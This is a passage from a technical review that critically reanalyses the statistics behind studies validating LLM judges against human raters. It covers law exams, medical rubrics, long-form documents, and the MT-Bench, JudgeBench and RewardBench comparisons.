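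Morabito and colleagues conclude that their judge, GPT-5, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, because both correlations average 0.30 across the three tasks. But they correlated the judge with the mean of three raters, and the raters only with one another. By the formula used for the physics essays, a fourth rater would be expected to correlate with that mean at about 0.50 on the images, 0.39 on the messages and 0.32 on the phrases. GPT-5 did slightly better than this on the images and about half as well on the messages and phrases, a difference hidden by the average. With 54 submissions per task, the margin of error is more than 0.2 either way, so the shortfall on the messages and phrases is likely but not certain. For the messages, GPT-5 had also read the job advertisement, which the raters had not.

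In the 2024 results, by contrast, the judges' average kappa with the human majority was 0.11 lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, and kappa among the three annotators was 0.13 lower. Badshah and Sajjad attribute the judges' weaker results to the deeper understanding that TruthfulQA requires, but agreement among the annotators fell by about as much. TruthfulQA was also only slightly more open-ended than TriviaQA in this experiment, because the judges received a reference answer for every question in both sets.

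## Long answers marked by experts

Law students answer exam questions with pages of argument, and two students who reach opposite results can both deserve high marks. No stored answer can serve as the standard, so researchers rely on experts. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews how people and models mark legal answers. Under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently, with weighty reasons. A defensible solution can still earn fewer points if its arguments are thin. An automated judge that compares scripts with a sample answer risks breaking this rule whenever a student takes a different approach.

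### How closely law professors agree

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, collected 80 answers to one contracts question from exams at 16 law schools. The professors graded the whole set on a five-point scale. Nagl counts 17 professors and adds that they had no scoring guide. The intraclass correlation for a single professor was 0.58.

An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers. Write *A* for the variance between answers, *M* for the variance that arises because some markers are stricter than others, and *E* for everything else, such as one marker's liking for one essay. Then

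ICC for one marker = A / (A + M + E)

ICC for the mean of *k* markers = A / (A + (M + E) / k)

The ICC is 1 if all markers agree on the mark for every answer. Some versions leave out *M*, so a marker who is strict with everyone does not lower the ICC. When the ICC is 0.58, the markers account for 42% of the variation in individual grades. Averaging the grades of 17 markers reduces that share, and the ICC of the mean is 0.96.

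Nagl cites the 0.58 as evidence that experts often disagree, while Klein and Hart thought it showed a high level of agreement. Two of Klein and Hart's other results are a bigger problem for validating a judge this way. Grades from two laymen correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average, and a combination of essay length and the student's admission test score correlated at 0.68. By the formula used for the physics essays, another professor's grades would have correlated at about 0.75, so a judge could come fairly close to a professor's result without understanding any law.

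An automated judge can correlate well with human raters and still have a specific weakness. Nagl and others recently built BenGER, a German benchmark of case solutions. Three reviewers who could not see one another's marks had an ICC of 0.63. The automated judge's marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' mean, about what a fourth reviewer would achieve (0.73). But the judge differed from people most on presentation and on answers that German law protects, in which a student had reached a result by a different path from the reference solution.

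Automated judges' scores may also match the majority view when experts interpret a rule differently. Nagl summarises a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners disagreed where the grading regulation gave no guidance. Of 26 automated judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority interpretation, and none reproduced the minority interpretation, which was also defensible.

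### What a rubric lets in and keeps out

A rubric can accept many answers if it gives credit for the steps of an argument instead of its conclusion. A law student can state the legal requirement, apply it to the facts and address the opposing argument whichever party they think should win. Law professors already seem to reward this. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) found in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* that high grades were associated with discussing major issues and arguing both sides.

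Even so, a rubric can exclude a sound answer that its author did not foresee, a problem Nagl describes in general terms. Suppose, for example, that the rubric for a contract dispute gives four points for deciding whether the parties made a contract and six for working out the damages. A student who argues convincingly that there was no contract has no damages to work out. The student can then get at most four of the ten points, but marking the answer out of four instead would allow full marks for much less work. Nagl proposes that the rubric include separate paths for defensible alternatives, with points set by the examiner, and that any answer on an unforeseen path go to the examiner.

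A rubric without such a path has the same flaw as an incomplete reference list. A judge and a human marker who both follow the rubric will agree perfectly in withholding the six points. Nagl found no tests of automated graders of legal answers with alternative solutions.

Rubrics usually bring automated judges closer to human markers. On 205 student scripts from four American law exams, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a bare prompt. Some of that gain may arise because a judge using the professor's rubric misses the same things the professor does. On a set of German exams, however, providing the marking scheme and sample solution raised GPT-5's agreement with human markers but lowered GPT-5.1's.

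Experts' rubric scores can be a poor standard for validating a judge. In JudgmentBench, another study in Nagl's review, practising lawyers assessed answers that models had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, their verdicts correlated with the intended order at 0.91, but their rubric scores did so at only 0.15. The study's design somewhat favours pairwise comparison, because the levels differed in every respect and nobody had validated the rubrics against marked answers. Even so, a judge that matched those rubric scores perfectly would have been nearly useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

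### Physicians and single criteria

With a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, researchers can check each verdict separately. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes a large set of such verdicts from physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of them in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Usually two physicians judged each case, deciding whether an answer met one of 34 criteria, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

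Because the physicians called the criterion met 77% of the time, their agreement was only about 0.38 after correcting for chance. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's developers found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but that is a low standard.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% to the individual case, but their model has no separate term for the case, so this figure includes both real differences between answers and disagreement about the same answer. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed implies that such disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of all the variation.

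Physicians disagreed no more often than usual where medicine itself is unsettled, but missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5. Fuller test cases might therefore improve agreement a little, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

An overall figure also hides differences between criteria. Human markers of a physics exam in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) had an ICC of 0.93 on one criterion and 0.41 on another. *Autorubric* (2026) reports high accuracy but a kappa of about zero for its judge on a chemistry criterion that 93% of answers met.

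### RubricEval

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a validation set of 3,486 single-criterion verdicts. Each concerns one requirement in a user's instructions, such as a word limit, a format or a persona. People wrote or checked the criteria, but models supplied most of the labels.

Four models first marked each response against its full checklist, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then marked the disputed criteria one at a time, giving reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy part of the set (2,034 items). If they still disagreed, two more models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons and gave verdicts. Items on which those two agreed went into the hard part (1,452 items), and the researchers dropped the rest. Two people later labelled a sample of 160 items and matched the models' labels on 85%.

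On the hard items, GPT-4o, a 2024 model that many benchmarks had used as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 56%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached 56%, GPT-5.1 reached 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%. These scores don't measure accuracy on ordinary criteria, because the researchers had removed everything the four models found easy. The o3 score is also suspect because the hard part included only items whose labels o3 had agreed with.

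RubricEval's labels also limit what it can measure. In an earlier test on disputed items, the final labelling step matched human verdicts 85% of the time. A careful person would therefore score only about 85% on the hard items, and the best judges already do. This means RubricEval can identify weak judges but cannot show whether a strong one is better than o3.

Judges did worst on criteria about staying on topic, formatting, general quality, completing the task and keeping up a persona. Some of these leave room for interpretation, but formatting mostly does not, and Pan and colleagues suggest checking it with ordinary programs.

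They also found that judges do better when they mark one criterion at a time than when they mark a whole checklist. With reasoning, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82% when it marked criteria one at a time and 70% when it used the checklist. The set exaggerates this gap, because it contains only criteria on which checklist marking had produced a dispute, and the easy labels come from marking one at a time. In a separate comparison that does not depend on those labels, three judges scored the same model's responses between 55% and 80% when they used a checklist without reasoning, and between 62% and 74% when they reasoned about each criterion separately. This made the judges more consistent with one another, but not necessarily more accurate.

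### From single verdicts to a total

Users of a rubric mostly want the total, and a judge's accuracy on single criteria does not determine the accuracy of the total. Suppose ten answers each meet six of ten one-point criteria, and a judge gets ten of its 100 verdicts wrong.

| Where the ten errors fall | Verdicts right | Totals right | Average total (true value 6) | Largest error in a total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
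| Five answers, each with one point wrongly given and one wrongly withheld | 90% | 10 of 10 | 6 | 0 |
| All ten answers, each with one point wrongly given | 90% | 0 of 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Two answers, each with five points wrongly withheld | 90% | 8 of 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, the errors cancel out. In the second, they raise every total but don't change the ranking. In the third, they make the scores for two answers badly wrong and don't affect the other eight, so a teacher with a pass mark of 5 would fail two students who should have passed.

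More criteria help only if the errors are independent. Suppose a judge gets a share *e* of its verdicts wrong, errs equally often in both directions, and has an average correlation φ between its errors on different criteria. With *n* criteria worth one point each, the typical error in the total is

typical error = √(n × e × (1 + (n − 1) × φ))

With *e* at 0.1 and independent errors, the error is 1 point out of 10 for ten criteria and 2 out of 40 for forty, so the relative error halves. If the errors are correlated with φ at 0.3, they are 1.9 out of 10 and 7.1 out of 40, and the longer rubric barely reduces the relative error. Errors may well correlate like this when a judge misinterprets an answer or favors its style.

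Adding up points can also hide an error serious enough to fail an answer. Nagl cites a Polish study in which an automated judge marked three model-written rulings for a public procurement exam. Although the judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rubric can make such an error an automatic fail, but someone has to define the error in advance, and the judge has to detect it.

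### Six collections of long documents

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, the broadest test of judges on long documents. Its six datasets cover five scenarios: research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. The documents average about 9,250 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests of judges.

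Seven models served as judges. One was used both with and without its reasoning mode, so the figures in the table are averages over eight judges. The figure for the reasoning task is the share of correct verdicts, and the figures for the other tasks are the share of pairs that the judge ordered the same way the human raters did.

| Work judged | Source of the human verdict | No guidance | With rubric | With reference |
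|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in Chinese | Mean score from three experts | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports in Chinese and English | Mean score from two annotators, or three after a large disagreement | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Surveys: structure | Rankings by two computer scientists | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Surveys: content | Rankings by two computer scientists | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Creative writing | Scores from professional writing evaluators | 58% | 58% | – |
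| Reasoning: is the final answer right? | At least two annotators with a reference answer | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| Medical reviews: insight | Mean preference of eight graduate students | 52% | 48% | 50% |

The only high figure, 82%, comes from a task that amounts to comparing an answer with a reference after a long introductory text. Chen and colleagues conclude from the other figures that reliable judging of long documents is far from solved. They are probably right, but the human verdicts vary so much in quality that the same percentage means different things in different rows.

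On the Chinese research reports, the experts agreed with one another 68% of the time. Judges with a rubric agreed with the experts' average 71% of the time, so they may have little room to improve.

Results on the second set of reports look much worse, partly because of the scoring. A judge that gives two reports the same mark is marked wrong unless the human marks also tie, and refusals and documents too long for the model count as errors. The real baseline is therefore below 50%. The annotators' mean marks had an ICC of 0.76, which implies about 0.61 for a single annotator, close to the law professors' 0.58. The annotators assessed structure, presentation and bias but did not check every fact, so a judge that penalised factual errors could agree with them less.

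For the medical reviews, the researchers averaged eight preferences and labelled whichever side the average favoured as the winner, however small the margin. Unless the eight preferences largely agreed, some of these labels are close to random, and no judge could match them reliably.

The judges scored only 58% on creative writing, which is harder to excuse because the preferences in that dataset were clear-cut and the texts offered few superficial cues. The dataset keeps a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. Its makers also matched the texts for length and removed those with factual or grammatical errors.

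Two of the failures Chen and colleagues describe suggest that length itself can mislead a judge. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The 12,000-token reply covered field simulation in general and gave the orientation problem a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. Another reply described the wrong streaming technology at length. The same judge gave it 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. Across the datasets, though, accuracy did not fall consistently as documents got longer.

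Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, report much higher agreement on writing tasks. Their judge, GPT-5.2, was given a rubric and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. Thirty-six people with writing backgrounds scored the same model-written texts. On texts written from scratch, the judge preferred the same text as people in 92% of comparisons. Without the reference, that fell to 56%, close to the judges' results on creative writing in LongJudgeBench. The reference seems to have served as an example of good work, since other texts could also be acceptable. The experiment does not show how the judge would score good writing that is very different from the reference.

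### The marking scale

The marking scale can also affect how closely human and automated marks agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models marked 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could give fractional marks, so every scale offered the same precision. The ICC between the average human mark and the average model mark was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

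Li and colleagues recommend a 0–5 scale, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the best and worst scales is not much larger than chance alone would produce with 150 items. It also came mostly from the six male students, whose agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while the female students' fell from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale, so that scale may have affected a few people's ratings more than the models'.

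The best scale also varied with the material. It was 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0–10 for answers to open-ended chat questions, though each result rests on only 25 items. The kind of task mattered far more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.91 for sentence similarity and 0.52 for the chat answers.

An ICC depends partly on how much the answers differ in quality. Agreement looked worse on the chat answers than on sentence similarity partly because the chat answers were closer together in quality, so even small differences in marks could change their order. The average gap between human and model marks was smaller on the chat answers, at 8.5% of the scale compared with 10.2% for sentence similarity.

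## Choosing the better of two answers in MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench

Three established public datasets test automated judges on pairwise comparison, and each has a different ground for calling an answer better.

### Where the labels come from

MT-Bench uses human preference. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions with follow-ups, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers two at a time without knowing which models had written them. Their instructions were to use ties sparingly. LMSYS (2023) released about 3,300 of these votes.

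*JudgeBench* treats the correct answer as the better one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took hard exam, logic, maths and programming questions with known answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each one several times. A program marked the answers, and a second model helped to remove those that had failed only because of their format. The researchers kept questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, which gave them 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, style gives the judge few clues about which is correct.

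*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" answers, constructed to have a clear winner. It tests reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. The coding pairs match a correct program with a buggy one, and many of the ordinary chat pairs match a strong model's answer with a weak model's. In the safety pairs, the chosen answer either refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous, so the label depends on a policy on refusals. In the 447 maths pairs, a person wrote the chosen solution and a model wrote the faulty one, so a judge might do well by recognising human writing.

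### The 2023 result

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while people agreed with one another on 81%. They concluded that strong models match human preferences about as well as people do. Both figures exclude ties. With ties included, they were 66% and 63%, and for the follow-up questions they were 66% and 67%.

The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the winner changed. The 85% therefore covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the same winner twice and the person also chose a winner.

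Leaving out ties can make judges look more alike than they are. Zheng and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with users on 64% of all pairs and the older GPT-3.5 on 54%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 83%. GPT-3.5 had given a firm verdict less often than GPT-4, and the second set of figures excluded the pairs on which it gave none.

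Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the two models being compared. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of MT-Bench comparisons when the gap was small and nearly 100% when it was large. The six models ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant, so the dataset contains many easy pairs.

The voting page may have raised GPT-4's score. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, the page showed GPT-4's reasoning and offered the voter a chance to switch. Voters were willing to switch in 34% of these cases. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the new votes replaced the old ones.

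*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) shows an extreme effect of ties. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged simulated interviews, and in one set of comparisons they gave the same verdict only 30.5% of the time. Counting a tie from either judge as agreement raised the figure to 86.5%, but under that rule a judge that called every pair a tie would score 100%.

### Twenty-one judges on three datasets

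In a June 2026 study, Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine companies on all three datasets and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They turned off or restricted the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what the newer models can do. The table gives percent agreement and Cohen's kappa for eight of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
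| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.511 | 96.4%, 0.841 | 95.6%, 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.489 | 95.6%, 0.875 | 94.3%, 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.465 | 66.4%, 0.283 | 89.2%, 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, 0.457 | 81.2%, 0.606 | 94.0%, 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2%, 0.451 | 66.7%, 0.309 | 88.3%, 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3%, 0.440 | 81.7%, 0.633 | 94.4%, 0.886 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8%, 0.430 | 86.8%, 0.715 | 92.0%, 0.834 |
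| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0%, 0.406 | 64.5%, 0.289 | 82.9%, 0.616 |
| Range of kappa, all 21 judges | 0.376–0.511 | 0.271–0.875 | 0.616–0.898 |

The judges' ranking by kappa changes a lot between datasets. Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rises from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three datasets.

Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the judges ranked eighth to 17th on MT-Bench are within 0.021 of one another, a difference too small to establish reliably with 2,391 comparisons. Llama's drop is much too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o dropped from eighth to 18th because JudgeBench consists of questions that it could not answer reliably. Tan and colleagues had seen the same effect with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged 64% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 45% of pairs made the same way from its own answers.

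### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that every judge's agreement on MT-Bench exceeds its kappa by 34 to 41 points. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, and write that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The arithmetic does not support that explanation. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. They describe MT-Bench as having three equally common labels, which would lower chance agreement to 33% and raise kappa to 0.78.

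The gap is wide because the two statistics cover different pairs. Percent agreement leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them, with "tie" as a third label.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 comparisons from MT-Bench, of which 900 (22.5%) were ties. For a worked example with the same share of ties, suppose that people call 225 of 1,000 pairs ties and choose the first and second answers equally often in the rest. The judge never calls a tie, and it picks the same winner as people do in 85% of the other 775 pairs.

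| Pairs counted | Number | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person chose a winner | 775 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 66% | 39% | 0.44 |

Putting the agreement from the first row next to the kappa from the second produces a gap of 41 points. Neither row has a gap that large. In general, if *t* is the share of ties and *q* is the judge's agreement on the remaining pairs, observed agreement on all pairs is (1 − *t*)*q* and chance agreement is (1 − *t*)/2. Kappa is then

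kappa = (2q − 1) × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

With *t* at 22.5%, this comes close to many of the published figures. It predicts 0.434 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.391 for GPT-4o-mini, and Norman and colleagues report 0.440 and 0.396. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.511 is well above the predicted 0.442, presumably because Gemini called some of the same ties as people. A judge's kappa on MT-Bench thus depends partly on how often it calls ties. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks sixth by percent agreement but 13th by kappa.

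Across the 21 judges, agreement averages 83% and the gap averages 39 points. Correcting the 83% for chance on the same pairs accounts for 17 of those points and ties account for the other 22, so the gap is a poor measure of how much chance contributes to a judge's score.

The percentages apparently leave out the judges' own ties as well. JudgeBench has no tied labels, so agreement and kappa should cover the same 350 pairs. But with balanced labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 96.4% would give a kappa of about 0.93, and the reported value is 0.841. The two figures are consistent if Gemini called about 17 pairs ties and the percentage ignored them. This would also explain why Gemini scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on agreement but lower on kappa.

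Missing ties does little harm when the goal is to find the better of two models, as long as the judge picks winners at random between equally good answers, but checking whether an update changed anything requires a judge that can recognise a tie.

A kappa of 0.48 is also better than it looks, because human raters agree with each other no more than that. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478 between human raters on MT-Bench, while the alphas for Norman and colleagues' judges range from 0.358 to 0.506. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that the raters' 82.7% agreement is misleading because it ignores chance, but the gap between that figure and the alpha may also come from ties. The 82.7% is close to what Zheng and colleagues found between people with ties excluded, and with two balanced labels it would give an alpha of about 0.65. *A Systematic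 Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) counts ties as a third label and reports a best kappa of 0.549 on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

### Balanced labels and chance

Balanced labels lower the agreement expected by chance, although Norman and colleagues claim that they raise it. In the earlier example of judges A and B, chance agreement was 82% on the skewed set and 50% on the balanced one.

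Norman and colleagues demonstrate this in their own appendix. The standard program for testing judges on RewardBench always puts the chosen answer first, so the correct label is always "first". A judge that picks the first answer in 90% of pairs then has 90% agreement, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. Every judge gets a kappa of zero, however good it is. Norman and colleagues therefore shuffled the order to balance the labels, and the kappas then ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

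The gap between agreement and kappa is smallest on RewardBench, at about 10 points, because agreement is high there and people's ties do not enter the calculation. With two balanced labels, the gap equals the judge's error rate, so an accurate judge must have a small gap. The paper attributes the small gap to imbalanced labels, but the labels were balanced after the shuffling.

### Why the judges bunch together on MT-Bench

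JudgeBench separates three of OpenAI's models as judges much more than MT-Bench does. On JudgeBench, kappa is 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the same models score 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

Disagreement among people limits how high a judge can score on MT-Bench. Under the earlier arithmetic for independent raters, two people who agree on 81% of pairs each choose the prevailing preference about 89% of the time. A judge that always chose the prevailing preference would therefore match an individual rater on only about 89% of pairs. On JudgeBench, a perfect judge can score 100% because only one answer in each pair is correct.

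Easy pairs shrink the differences between judges more than disagreement among voters does, because they raise the scores of weak judges. The worst of the 21 judges still agreed with people on 79% of MT-Bench pairs, about 10 points below the limit. Disagreement among voters shrinks the differences by only about a fifth, so without it the observed spread of 6 points would be about 8. On JudgeBench, whose selection removed easy questions, the spread is 32 points. RewardBench falls in between, since its labels are clear but many of its pairs are easy.

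A wide spread of scores makes a dataset good at separating judges, but only in the ability it tests. On JudgeBench, that ability is close to the ability to solve the problems. When Tan and colleagues had models answer the questions themselves, GPT-4o solved 55% of them and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. Coding was an exception, as Claude solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. JudgeBench contains no travel blogs, letters or advice, so a judge that is very bad at assessing prose could still rank first.

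MT-Bench does include such requests, but its voters may miss an error in a well-written answer and prefer it. It also has too few votes per pair to show how a larger group would divide. That takes many ratings of the same answer, such as the 25 in the Infinity-Chat dataset. A developer who chose Llama 3.3 70B because it ranked fifth on MT-Bench would have a judge that picks the correct answer on JudgeBench only two times in three, though it may still judge travel blogs well.

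### Position and length

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues measured position bias, the effect of answer order on a judge's verdict, using pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for 24%. The bias nearly disappeared when one answer was much better. When GPT-3.5's answers were compared with LLaMA-13B's, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs.

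The best judges of 2026 are much more consistent, even on hard pairs. Reversing the order of the answers changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict on 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs and 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were 18.9% and 36.7%.

Qwen was also the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench. When Norman and colleagues ran it several times on the same pairs in the same order, its verdicts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988, and its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 12.2% of pairs. A judge can be both repeatable and sensitive to order, though Norman and colleagues call this a paradox. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict on every run, but the verdict would be useless because it wouldn't depend on the quality of the answers. They rightly warn that a developer who checks only whether a judge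 repeats itself will miss its sensitivity to order.

But their measure of position bias needs correcting. They define it as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that one position wins, and report 0.192 for Qwen. A judge can favour a position only on pairs where reversing the order changes its verdict. If Qwen called no ties and its verdict changed on 18.9% of pairs, always in favour of the same position, that position would win 59.5% of comparisons, a distance of 0.095. The published value is about twice that, so it is probably the difference between the shares won by the two positions. If so, neither Qwen nor Gemini 2.5 Flash would exceed the study's threshold for severe bias, 0.10, under the stated definition.

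An average across positions can also hide unstable verdicts. Minimax M2.7 has a reported position bias of only 0.020, but its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs changed when the answers were swapped. The changes went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. Some were probably random, because Minimax was also the least repeatable judge on that dataset.

Zheng and colleagues tested length bias by padding 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the list items, then put the reworded items in front of the originals. The longer answers contained nothing new, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred them in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

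Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias has become small, at least with the one prompt they used. This is weaker evidence than the padding test, which kept the content the same, because a preference for long answers could go unnoticed if the longer answers in the dataset were often worse. The correlations are also oddly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02, and an unbiased judge should show a positive one if better models write fuller answers. Combining the two orders may have cancelled the effect, but the published description does not make this clear.

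### How selection sets the agreement figure

SubjectiveSet, which Cao, Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, shows how much agreement can depend on which items are chosen. It contains 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources, including all three datasets in this section. Twenty-one models judged every pair, and on average two models agreed on 74.0% of the pairs.

The researchers then selected the 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges who chose a winner had sided with the minority. Two judges agreed on average 49.8% of the time on these pairs and 81.1% of the time on the rest. The same judges with the same prompts therefore appear to choose almost at random on one part of the collection and fairly reliably on the other.

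The selection rule almost determines the lower figure. If all 21 judges choose a winner, the most uneven split that qualifies is 14 to 7. Of the 210 possible pairs of judges, 91 then agree on one answer and 21 on the other, so the agreement rate is 53.3%. The most even split, 11 to 10, gives 47.6%. Agreement on the selected pairs of answers therefore had to fall between these values, whatever the questions were about. Cao, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement is expected.

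The rule selected 7.7% of the RewardBench pairs as contested, 22.6% of the MT-Bench pairs and 26.9% of the JudgeBench pairs. RewardBench's low share is to be expected, because its pairs were built to have a clear winner. Disagreement between judges is not always a matter of taste, since one answer in each of the JudgeBench pairs is wrong.

Cao, Liu and colleagues also had the judges compare the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which home workout plan was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a stable verdict on insight found the first more insightful. The judges seem to have weighed these two qualities differently. Across the selected pairs, agreement on individual qualities was 84.3%, which the researchers call a hidden consensus.

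That figure also depends on which comparisons the researchers counted. They included a comparison on a quality only if each of the two judges had chosen the same answer in both orders, which happened in 18.7% of cases. The overall verdicts came from a single order, so they had no such requirement. When the researchers kept undecided comparisons as a third category, using 19 of the judges and the full collection, the result reversed, with an average kappa of 0.425 for the individual qualities and 0.491 for the overall choice.

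## Infinity-Chat and its twenty-five ratings per answer

Infinity-Chat is a dataset of requests that people typed into a chatbot, published with 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built it mainly to study how alike the answers of different language models are. Their paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). The dataset is useful for validating judges because it gives a rough idea of how often people ask for something that has many good answers, and it has enough ratings per answer to show how raters disagree.

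### How many requests are open-ended

The requests come from WildChat, a million conversations published by the research institute Ai2, which gave people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in exchange for their chat histories. Jiang and colleagues kept 37,426 single requests to GPT-4 that were in English, not flagged as toxic and between 15 and 200 characters long. GPT-4o then removed greetings and gibberish, and decided whether each remaining request had one best response or several equally valid ones. It classed 26,070 (75%) as open-ended and 8,817 (25%) as closed.

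"How many atoms are contained in 6.71 grams of sulfur?" is closed, and "Write a metaphor involving time" is open-ended. A request to name an optimisation technique used in machine learning is also open-ended, although any answer is either right or wrong. Some open-ended requests are therefore a matter of taste, while others have many correct answers.

To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers showed 100 of the open-ended requests to three people each. A majority agreed that the request was open-ended for 89 of them. These people also estimated how many reasonable answers each request had, and 81% of the estimates were three or more, while 35% were more than twenty. The paper describes these as percentages of queries, but they are consistent with percentages of 251 individual estimates. Three people per request would have given 300 estimates, and the other 49 are probably missing because people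 who thought a request had only one answer skipped the question. Counting those 49 as "fewer than three" lowers the figures to 68% and 29%. People also gave very different estimates for the same request. For one request, one person estimated fewer than three reasonable answers and the other two estimated more than twenty.

Suppose a chatbot receives this mix of requests, and its developer has validated a judge only on closed questions, where it is right 95% of the time. Those questions make up only a quarter of the requests, so the judge's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 24% to 99%, even if every open-ended answer had a right verdict.

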